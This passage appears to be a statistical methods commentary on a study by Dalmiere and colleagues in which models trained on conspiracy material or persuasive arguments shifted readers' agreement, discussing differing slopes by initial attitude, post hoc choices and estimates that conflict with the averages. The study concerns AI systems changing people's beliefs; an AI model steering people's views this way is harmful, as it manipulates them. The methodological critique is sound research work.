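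Average agreement rose by 0.10 points on the rating scale with the conspiracy-trained model and by 0.18 after training on persuasive arguments. The final stage added almost nothing, and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral statements. But the slope of attitude change on initial attitude differed between the five groups (p < 0.001). When the analysis used one slope for all groups, initial attitude seemed not to matter (p = 0.155).

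Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the different slopes, because random assignment should make it equally strong in every group. The limits of the scale could still affect the slopes, since people who already agreed strongly had little room to agree more.

Dalmiere and colleagues therefore let each group have its own slope and estimated effects at three levels of initial agreement. The model trained on persuasive arguments had an advantage over the conspiracy-trained one of 0.146 at the low level, 0.075 at the median and 0.019 at the high level. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they do not report a separate test of whether these two groups' slopes differ, so the decline is only suggestive.

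The estimates for the other two comparisons conflict with the study's own averages. For instance, the adjusted mean for the final training stage is 0.007 higher than for the previous stage, but the estimate at the median is 0.121 lower. The study also used only one trained model per stage, so no number of readers could show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

Safety researchers who find different slopes can likewise report the effect at a few baselines chosen in advance, with a confidence interval for each. These baselines should lie in the range where both groups have models. If every model in family A starts below 70% and every model in family B starts above it, a comparison at 70% requires extending both lines beyond the data.
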